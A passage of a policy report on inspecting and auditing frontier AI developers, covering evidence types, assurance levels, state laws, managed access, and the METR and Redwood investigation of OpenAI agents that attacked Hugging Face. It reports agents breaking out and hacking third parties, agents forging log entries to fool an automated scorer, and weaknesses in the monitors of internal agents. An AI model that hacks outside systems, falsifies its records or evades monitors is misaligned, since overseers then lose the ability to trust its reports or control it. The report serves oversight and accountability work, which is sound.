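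### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company promised, who approved a release, and when | Work nobody wrote down, and papers someone wrote afterwards |
| Logs | Which tests ran, which safeguards were on, what an agent did | Events nobody recorded, and entries that staff or agents changed |
| Interviews | Why people made a decision, and where the records are | Whatever people forget, hide or never knew |
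| Querying the model | How one version behaves on the day of the test | Earlier versions, abilities the tester fails to draw out, and what the company did |
| Access to the model's internals | Whether this is the version customers use, and sometimes signs that it is hiding an ability | What staff knew or decided |
| Computing records | How much computing took place, where and when | What it was for, and equipment the inspector doesn't know about |

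If a report alleges that a developer weakened a safeguard, an inspector can start by sending the public version of the model the same dangerous requests every week to see whether it begins to answer them. But the developer could restore the safeguard before a formal test, so the inspector also needs the change history of the filters and instructions around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a modest change, such as relaxing a filter or giving a model a new tool, can greatly alter the risk although the model itself stays the same. The documents may describe only the intended safeguard, so the inspector can also ask engineers who changed it and why.

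To prove that a developer failed to report an incident, an investigator must establish what happened and when the company found out. Agent logs and computing records can help show what happened, while staff messages and interviews can help show when the company knew. The victim's logs are especially valuable because the developer never controlled them. Questioning the model would add little, since it normally has no memory of what other copies of it did. Studying its internals might help explain its behaviour but couldn't show when the company found out.

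Showing that a security claim is false requires different evidence. Suppose a company says that only a few employees can copy its model weights. The inspector would compare the claim with the access lists and download logs, then ask a specialist to try to break in. Success would make the claim doubtful, but failure wouldn't prove it, since a better-equipped thief might still succeed. Testing the public product could be misleading, because a company can protect its customer accounts well and its weight storage badly. To prove a breach of SB 53, the investigator would also have to overcome the law's good-faith exception.

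Undisclosed internal use of a model is the hardest of these violations to find from outside, because outsiders can't query a model they don't know exists. Staff who use the model every day are the best witnesses, and an inspector can use access logs to confirm their accounts. Without a witness, the inspector would have to compare how much computing the company could have done with how much it can explain.

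Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer's records account for 60 million, the inspector should ask about the other 12 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken. But if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the unexplained hours would amount to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That is about a sixth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, so the company could not have used those hours to train a new one from scratch in that month, but it could easily have run an existing one for its staff.

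These figures are invented, and real accounts would be messier. Brundage and colleagues say this kind of computing audit is technically challenging, and they expect less thorough audits to accept a company's figures without checking them.

### Following up a skipped assessment

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-6 Astra, for example, alleges that OpenAI published no risk tier for loss of control. To turn that allegation into a finding, an investigator would start with OpenAI's framework and Astra's system card, which establish what OpenAI promised, when it released the model and that the tier is missing. These documents can't show whether anyone assessed the risk privately.

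The investigator would then demand the assessment, the release checklist and the record of the decision to release Astra. OpenAI's promise to use tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable", so the demand should also cover any decision that a tier was not practicable, including who made it and when. The investigator would also need the files' editing histories because someone could have written the assessment after the complaint arrived.

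If OpenAI produced an assessment, the test logs should show whether the tests behind it ran before the release, and on a version close enough to the one released. Computing records would give a second set of dates. The investigator could then separately interview the person who ran the tests and the person who approved the release, and ask what each had seen at the time. Rerunning a few of the tests would help expose invented results, although genuine results can also change when a test is rerun.

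None of this requires testing Astra for new dangers, because the model's behavior wouldn't establish whether OpenAI did the assessment. Astra could behave perfectly for a month even though OpenAI skipped the assessment, or try to escape after OpenAI had assessed it carefully and been wrong.

The investigation could end in several ways:

- OpenAI assessed loss of control before release and published the result under another name, which would leave little of the complaint.
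- It made the assessment on time but published no summary, which may breach SB 53's separate duty to publish one.
- It made the assessment only after the release, which would probably break its framework if the framework required the work before launch.
- Nobody made the assessment, and nobody decided beforehand that it was unnecessary. OpenAI would then have trouble defending both the omission and its public statement that it complies.

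A missing file would not by itself prove that a developer skipped an assessment. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers information that developers redact from published documents, and it may not cover assessments they never published. But a developer would have a weak defence if it could find neither the file nor the test logs and its staff remembered nothing about the assessment.

### What an auditor can conclude at each level

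*Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors, several of whom work for groups that evaluate models, including METR. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far an audit can be trusted. Its cost figures are the authors' own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal information | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
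| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to important systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across the company | The company ran the tests it described and followed its release procedure | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring or involves several parties |
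| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; tests of the hardware; visits at short notice | The company kept to an agreed computing limit even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; chips that someone compromised before delivery |

An auditor at AAL-1 relies mostly on the company's own account of how it works, so an audit at that level could easily miss a skipped assessment. At AAL-2, the auditor reads the decision records and repeats some of the tests. The investigation of Astra would need much the same work. Detecting undisclosed internal use would probably take AAL-3. An auditor who suspected that managers were lying would need AAL-3 to detect most kinds of concealment and AAL-4 to detect the most elaborate.

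In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and tentatively expected them to become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively. Even a thorough private audit of a frontier developer this winter would therefore probably reach AAL-2 at best.

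The levels also don't cover what happens when a company refuses access. The paper suggests that auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do. That might embarrass the company, but the auditor still wouldn't have the missing logs.

Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors, unlike inspectors, to collaborate with the company, which may fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, since the company has a reason to be frank and the problem gets fixed. But someone who reported a violation might read a clean audit and never learn that they had been right.

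### METR's and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

The fullest outside examination of a frontier developer so far began by invitation, when OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 to let METR and Redwood investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

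The agreement limited the three researchers to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the last question, on whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The researchers planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the data behind their early drafts had gaps.

They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke at some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were also in the first set. The larger set was much better evidence because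 it could include agents that had used the board without attacking anyone.

Nobody could read all this in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost about that much.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of a few percentage points. Many transcripts had small pieces missing, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done there.

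Their most important finding for future inspectors is that at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the collection, contained false entries that agents had created on purpose. An agent would appear to run a command, but the result shown came from somewhere else. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The researchers thought the agents believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts and were trying to fool it, not people, but the false entries would also mislead an inspector who trusted them.

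They also had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not query the internal model behind most of the attack.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' misconduct, although other copies of the model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A public inspector with the same volume of logs would face the same difficulty and should probably use another developer's model as a check.

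OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers, who took no payment, said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. One redaction they noted concerned how the internal model was trained and used.

The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned remedies would work. A regulator would ask these questions first. So although the report is strong evidence of what the agents did, it offers little evidence of whether the company broke the law. For example, it isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped, as California alleges in its pending lawsuit.

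OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. That helps, but OpenAI again chose both the advisers and their task.

In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader on the web forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access US air-crash investigators get, by law if necessary. The criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI extended the visit and handed over far more than it had to. But another company could lawfully have refused to let the researchers in at all.

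METR wants developers to log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the past, METR has relied partly on material it could not check itself. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it read the model's reasoning but also took reassurance from OpenAI's written answers to a checklist, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

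### Auditors under state law and the White House Accord

Illinois's compulsory annual audits, which start in 2028, should be reasonably good at catching a skipped assessment, because auditors check whether the developer followed its framework. But the finding could come many months after the model's release. A complaint from the public can't start an audit, though it might lead Illinois officials to use their right to request further access.

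California will regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence.

SB 813 originally offered developers much stronger legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave a company civil immunity for harm caused by a model if an approved private body had certified it. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts will have to decide how much an audit helps a defendant.

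Under SB 813, a verification organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must send the state an annual report about its methods, governance and funding. The bill does not require it to send the state its findings about any developer.

AB 1405 is stricter. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), from 2029 auditors must register before auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must say whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limitations.

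The agency can investigate auditors who break these rules, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This could help someone with a complaint about an old model, because the Attorney General could try to subpoena the audit file from the auditor as well as from the developer.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. The register's start date is less certain, because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on tougher measures, including stationing verifiers inside laboratories and having them check companies' frameworks and risk assessments.

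The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, will bring in auditors sooner. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides how its controls are meant to operate, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was operating as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method.

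At a meeting with President Trump's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have to begin before the company has settled the standards for the audit.

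| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Can a public complaint start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer; officials get a redacted copy | No |
| California's verification organizations | Whoever commissions the audit, usually the developer | Usually the developer | The client | No |
| White House Accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board | No |
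| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI supplied computing | OpenAI, then the public, after redactions | No |
| Mine inspection after a miner's complaint | The government | The government | The government and the mine operator; the complainant if it finds nothing | Only one from miners or their representative |

### Can private auditors replace public inspectors?

Speed is a good argument for private auditors. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood 13 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and they published four weeks later. At that point, Alabama was still waiting for answers to its subpoena, and California had not opened its formal investigation.

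The private researchers probably also saw more than California's Attorney General did before he sued. OpenAI disputes his complaint about its answers, but it clearly showed METR and Redwood a great deal. OpenAI had less to fear from them because they could not sue and it could redact their report. Developers will usually be more open with people who can't punish them, and a law that made auditors report violations to the government might reduce that openness.

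Private auditors also have an advantage in expertise. Few officials have read thousands of pages of agents' reasoning, and a private group can learn at one developer what to look for at the next. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill.

BSA, a software industry trade association, told California that it was premature for a single state to create its own framework for verification organizations. It also argued that companies can act responsibly in ways that avoid the concerns third-party audits raise. That argument would be easier to accept if outsiders had another way to check whether companies were acting responsibly. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring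 independent audits, assessments*.

But a company that chooses and pays its auditor still has a lot of influence over the result. California bans paying auditors by results, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees would earn about 17% of its audit income from each, so losing one would hurt. Working without payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator also needs the company to let it back in.

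Private audits are therefore a reasonable way to check routine paperwork, such as records of whether a developer carried out the assessments it promised. They are poorly suited to following up an allegation that managers are hiding something, because the auditor can examine only what the contract allows and nobody outside the company can compel an audit.

California could fix much of this once it has a register of auditors. A short amendment could let the Attorney General respond to a credible report by choosing a registered auditor, charging the developer for the work and receiving the full findings. The auditor would then depend on the state for its next job, and the state would get specialists it could not afford to employ all year. The amendment would also have to give the auditor a right of access, since registration alone does not give an auditor the power to inspect a developer's files.

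## How can a laboratory be inspected without leaking its secrets?

A right of access would bring outsiders close to files that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. A visit that led to the theft of a dangerous model could do more harm than the violation that prompted it. Weapons inspectors have a similar problem at chemical and nuclear sites and deal with it through managed access, which keeps unrelated secrets hidden during a visit.

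Much of that method would work at a frontier developer, but someone has to decide what stays covered. In the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in 2026, the companies made most of those decisions.

### What a developer has to guard

| Secret | Harm if it escapes | How it could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring | As very large files, which take time to copy |
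| Architectures (the internal designs of models) and training methods | Rivals and other states can build similar models sooner | In someone's memory |
| Findings on biological, chemical or cyber weapons | Someone could skip part of the work of making one | In a paragraph of a report |
| Unpatched flaws in safeguards or monitoring | Attackers can use them until the company fixes them | In a paragraph of a report |
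| Layout and control of computing clusters | A thief or saboteur can plan a way in | In a diagram or a stolen password |

The weights are probably the most dangerous thing to lose, but their size makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. If the developer limited the connection out of an inspection room to a megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take more than eleven days, while an inspector's written report could be sent in seconds.

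That limit would not protect an architecture, because an engineer might be able to explain its important idea in a sentence. A developer can protect that idea only by controlling who learns it, which is why companies are reluctant to show their designs to evaluators who may later work with a competitor.

METR's account of its own security similarly puts its partners' architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive category, above access to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards (METR, 2026). That order makes sense for an organisation that depends on companies' trust. A public authority might reverse part of it, since a model without safeguards could harm people outside the company, while a leaked release date mostly harms the company itself.

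### Why an inspector adds risk

Inspections add people who could be bribed, threatened or deceived, and laptops and copied files that could be stolen. Inspectors also bring together information that a careful company keeps separate. A case file might contain the results of a weapons test, a flaw in the safeguards and the name of the cluster that holds the model. An authority that inspected several developers would have such files on all of them, so a foreign intelligence service might find the authority a better target than any one company.

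METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server when a programming error switched off the login page. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key, the credential it used to reach a developer's models, by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and it wasn't paying for the credits.

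In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a route into a database of unpublished results, which by another mistake included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the vulnerability and reported it. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

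These attackers were probably ordinary criminals, and METR had already invested in security. A foreign intelligence service could spend years on the same target and recruit someone inside it. Locked-down laptops and strong logins should stop most opportunists, but the safest protection against a state is for the inspector never to take the secret out of the laboratory.

Careless talk is a smaller but more common risk. METR (2026) reports that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn to keep sensitive names out of calendar entries, which may appear on a screen outside a meeting room. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, since a few such denials would reveal what it can access. An inspection authority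 would need similar habits, which could frustrate the person who made a report, because the authority might refuse to say even whether it had visited the laboratory.

### Managed access

Chemical and nuclear inspectors use four techniques that would carry over to a frontier developer.

| Technique | At a weapons-related site | At a frontier developer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrouding | Staff cover equipment and papers unrelated to the question | Inspectors read files in a room on site, with unrelated names and designs hidden and no copying | The company covers the evidence itself |
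| Sampling | Inspectors test a little material for one substance | Staff run a search that the inspector wrote, and it returns only the answer | Staff run a different search |
| Random selection | Inspectors choose a few rooms or containers from many | Inspectors choose a few logs or releases from many | The one bad file isn't among them |
| Alternative proof | The site offers other evidence in place of what it won't show | One cleared inspector reads a secret page and answers an agreed question | The other evidence answers a slightly different question |

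If the company's staff run the searches, the inspector doesn't need to use the system herself, but she has to trust what appears on the screen. Agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to make one command look like another in their logs, and a dishonest engineer could do the same. One defence is for the inspector to ask for records she already has from another source. If Hugging Face had given her ten entries from its own logs, for instance, she could check whether the developer's search found the matching activity.

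Tests of a model are harder to arrange. If the authority runs them on its own computers, it needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second place to steal them from. If it runs them at the developer, the developer may be able to watch. The EU's rules let the Commission order a provider to switch off logs that would reveal what evaluators are doing, but the provider would also use those logs to notice an evaluator stealing something. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the logs encrypted and give the key to someone outside both organisations, who would open them only if there were signs of a leak.

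Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing another practice from older industries, letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share. But METR and Redwood had trouble with an OpenAI model that was too sympathetic to misbehaving agents, so an inspector should hesitate to rely on a summary written by the developer's own model.

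### One visit from arrival to report

Suppose an engineer tells an authority that her employer, a frontier developer, turned off monitoring of its internal agents for several days in March to speed up a training run. The authority can legally inspect the company and has already ordered it to preserve its logs.

Three inspectors with security clearance arrive. They leave their phones and laptops at the entrance, and the company shows them to a room with two screens, no printer and no internet connection. The lead inspector says she has come to find out whether the monitoring was off, when, and who approved it. She doesn't say whether anyone complained. The company says it wants to keep hidden its customers' names, the location of the cluster and the architecture of an unreleased model.

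An engineer then runs the inspectors' search on the monitoring system's settings while they watch. The search finds three gaps in monitoring, totaling 61 hours. To check whether the record omits any others, the inspectors pick 30 of the month's remaining 683 hours at random and ask for the monitor's output from each. If the monitoring had secretly been off for a tenth of those 683 hours, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 30 looked normal. But if it had been off for just one of them, the inspectors would have only about a 4% chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore expose repeated lapses, but the authority still needs a witness to detect a single one reliably.

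That afternoon the inspectors interview five engineers in private, including the one who complained. Another says that speed was not a factor, and that the monitor didn't work on the new model because the model wrote down too little of its reasoning. The company confirms this but refuses to show the design document because it describes the architecture.

The inspectors can't ignore the document, because it might show that the company knew the monitor would fail and went ahead anyway. They agree that one of them will read the two relevant pages beside a company lawyer, without taking notes, and answer one written question about whether the document predicted the failure before the first gap. She reads the pages and the date, and answers yes.

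Before the inspectors leave, the company's security staff check their notes for the listed secrets. The staff may ask for deletions, which are left as marked gaps, but they can't change the conclusions. The authority keeps one full copy of the report on a system with no outside connection. The public version includes the 61 hours, the job titles of those who approved the decision and the finding that the company had been warned, but omits the design. Together, the inspectors have learned one architectural secret, and none has handled the weights.

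### METR's access at Anthropic

No authority has yet inspected a frontier developer in that way, but private evaluators have negotiated some of the same limits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies were preparing at the time to take in embedded evaluators, outside researchers with continuing access inside a developer.

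Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

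Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information, but that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

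A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may discuss anything outside those categories with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

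Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

These terms are a large improvement on earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied on documents that Anthropic chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees. An evaluator who works in the developer's office and has access to its internal systems can also find files that nobody thought to share, or learn about a failed test in casual conversation with staff.

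The exclusion of architecture is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own standards. According to Infobae, the company says that evaluators need access not only to its models but also to how it trained them and how their safeguards work. An evaluator can learn a lot about training without seeing the architecture, but not everything. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic says the excluded categories have a high risk of leaking, and that fear is reasonable for a secret that a person can memorize.

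METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some control over publication is easy to defend on this subject, because an accurate account of what a model can do might help someone do it. But Anthropic gave Reuters a more general reason, saying it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship.

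Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't choose them. Anthropic chose METR and wrote the list of exclusions, and nothing published suggests that METR could stay if Anthropic withdrew the invitation.

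### OpenAI's pilot and its redactions

OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement on 22 October. One employee of METR and one of Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for signs of misalignment, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, Hindustan Times reported.

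OpenAI may have had a good reason for the redaction, since publishing a flaw in a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to misuse the agents it monitors, and perhaps a future agent that reads about it. But that reason lasts only until the company fixes the flaw. Such a redaction should have an end date, after which the finding is published or the company explains why the flaw remains. The public accounts of the pilot mention no such date.

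Readers know more about what OpenAI removed from the report on the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report to the company. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures about the transcripts. None of this seems to have changed the conclusions, but readers can't check a paraphrase of an agent's motives against the original.

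The researchers also knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. A public inspector would feel less of this pressure, because the developer couldn't refuse the next visit.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much to show outsiders. The company told the Wall Street Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers it later dismissed, says he warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

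| Limit | Who decided it | What the evaluator could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No model architectures, customer data or privileged information (Anthropic and METR) | Anthropic | Publish its findings without them |
| Redactions in predefined categories (Anthropic and METR) | Anthropic | Say publicly whether they were justified |
| Approval before publication (Anthropic and SecureBio) | Anthropic | Ask for more freedom after the review |
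| Period covered by the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | State the limit in the report |
| No queries to the main model behind the attack | OpenAI, which said it had also shut out its own researchers | State the limit in the report |
| Thirty passages of raw reasoning | OpenAI | Paraphrase the rest |
| Redacted findings in the October pilot | OpenAI | Say that OpenAI had redacted some |

In its own proposals, made the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A company observer who sat with the evaluators all day would make private interviews impossible, which is a strong argument against that form of protection. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once is easier to defend, but it would leave fewer experts available. METR already keeps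 its projects separate internally, so different teams could probably serve different companies.

### When outside testing goes wrong

During an inspection, a model can also get out of its test environment. In 2026, Claude models reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside contractor. The test environments were meant to be closed but were misconfigured. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations for a time. It resumed them after strengthening the test environments, adding real-time monitoring and setting stricter requirements for third parties, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

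These incidents don't show that outsiders are more careless than developers. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But an outside test involves two organisations, and each may assume that the other has blocked internet access.

An authority that wants to test a model's ability to hack should have to meet the same safety requirements as the developer. Someone would need to confirm in writing that the test environment was closed, and one named person, awake and present, would need the power to stop the run. The authority should also settle beforehand who pays if an agent escapes, since the developer and the inspectors could otherwise blame each other.

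An inspector can settle most allegations from records, without a test like this.

### Secrets that matter to safety

The companies reasonably argue that some secrets are too valuable to share widely. Their designs may determine who wins a competition worth trillions of dollars, and an evaluator who has seen them could later work for a competitor. A leak could also endanger the public by helping a less careful developer or a hostile state build a dangerous model sooner.

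The critics reply that an inspector may most need the facts a company most wants to hide. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

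Architecture is the clearest example of the overlap. Companies and evaluators rely heavily on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and some new designs would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. An evaluator who can't see the design may not know whether a short, harmless-looking transcript shows all of the model's reasoning or a small part of it. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Both kinds of access can reveal how a company works.

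The critics are right about some allegations and not others. To check whether OpenAI assessed loss of control before releasing GPT-6 Astra, an inspector needs to know what was decided and when, but almost nothing about Astra's architecture. But an inspector who was refused the design could hardly determine whether OpenAI could still monitor Astra's reasoning after changing that design. A fixed list of forbidden subjects, like Anthropic's, treats the two cases alike. It would be better to ask, each time a developer refuses to disclose something, whether the secret is relevant to the allegation and whether the inspector could get the answer another way.

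The two kinds of secret also need different protection. If a leak would mainly cost the company money, a cleared official with a legal duty of confidence can see the information, though the public may not need to. If a leak could help someone make a weapon, very few people should see the information, even within the authority. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing redacted reports and sending full ones to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. That works well for commercial secrets, but when the secret is a recipe for a weapon or a working attack, even the full report should probably state only the conclusion and leave the method at the laboratory.

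### A neutral official

When inspection is voluntary, the developer decides whether its own refusals of inspectors' requests are justified. Letting the inspectors decide would also be risky, because they have a reason to ask for everything and may underestimate the danger of a leak. A legislature could instead appoint an official independent of both to rule on each refusal.

The developer would have to say in writing what it wanted to withhold and why. The official would look at the material on site, hear both sides, and decide within perhaps two working days. There would be four possible rulings:

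- the inspectors may see the material;
- one cleared inspector may see it, without taking notes;
- the developer must provide other evidence that answers the same question;
- the developer may withhold it.

The inspectors' report would record every ruling, so readers would know how much the developer had withheld with permission. The authority could go to court if the developer defied a ruling, and the developer could ask a judge to suspend a ruling it thought dangerous.

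METR has already done a small part of this job. Anthropic gave it the full text of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions in the public version, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. Readers who can't see the missing passages learn a good deal from hearing that someone has read them and found the reasons sound. But METR could only give an opinion, and Anthropic could have kept the passages secret even if METR had disagreed.

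The official would be one more person who knew the secrets, and an obvious target for spies. Viewing material only at the laboratory and keeping technical detail out of written rulings would reduce that risk. A bigger difficulty is that the few people who can tell whether a design is relevant to safety have mostly worked for a developer or hope to. The official could have technical advisers, but they would need to disclose those ties and stay away from cases involving a recent employer.

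A developer could also stall by objecting to every file. In response, the official could rule on objections in groups and charge the developer for those with no serious basis. Inspectors could continue reviewing the uncontested files in the meantime, and the preservation order would stay in force until the last ruling.

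## What would the bills before Congress change?

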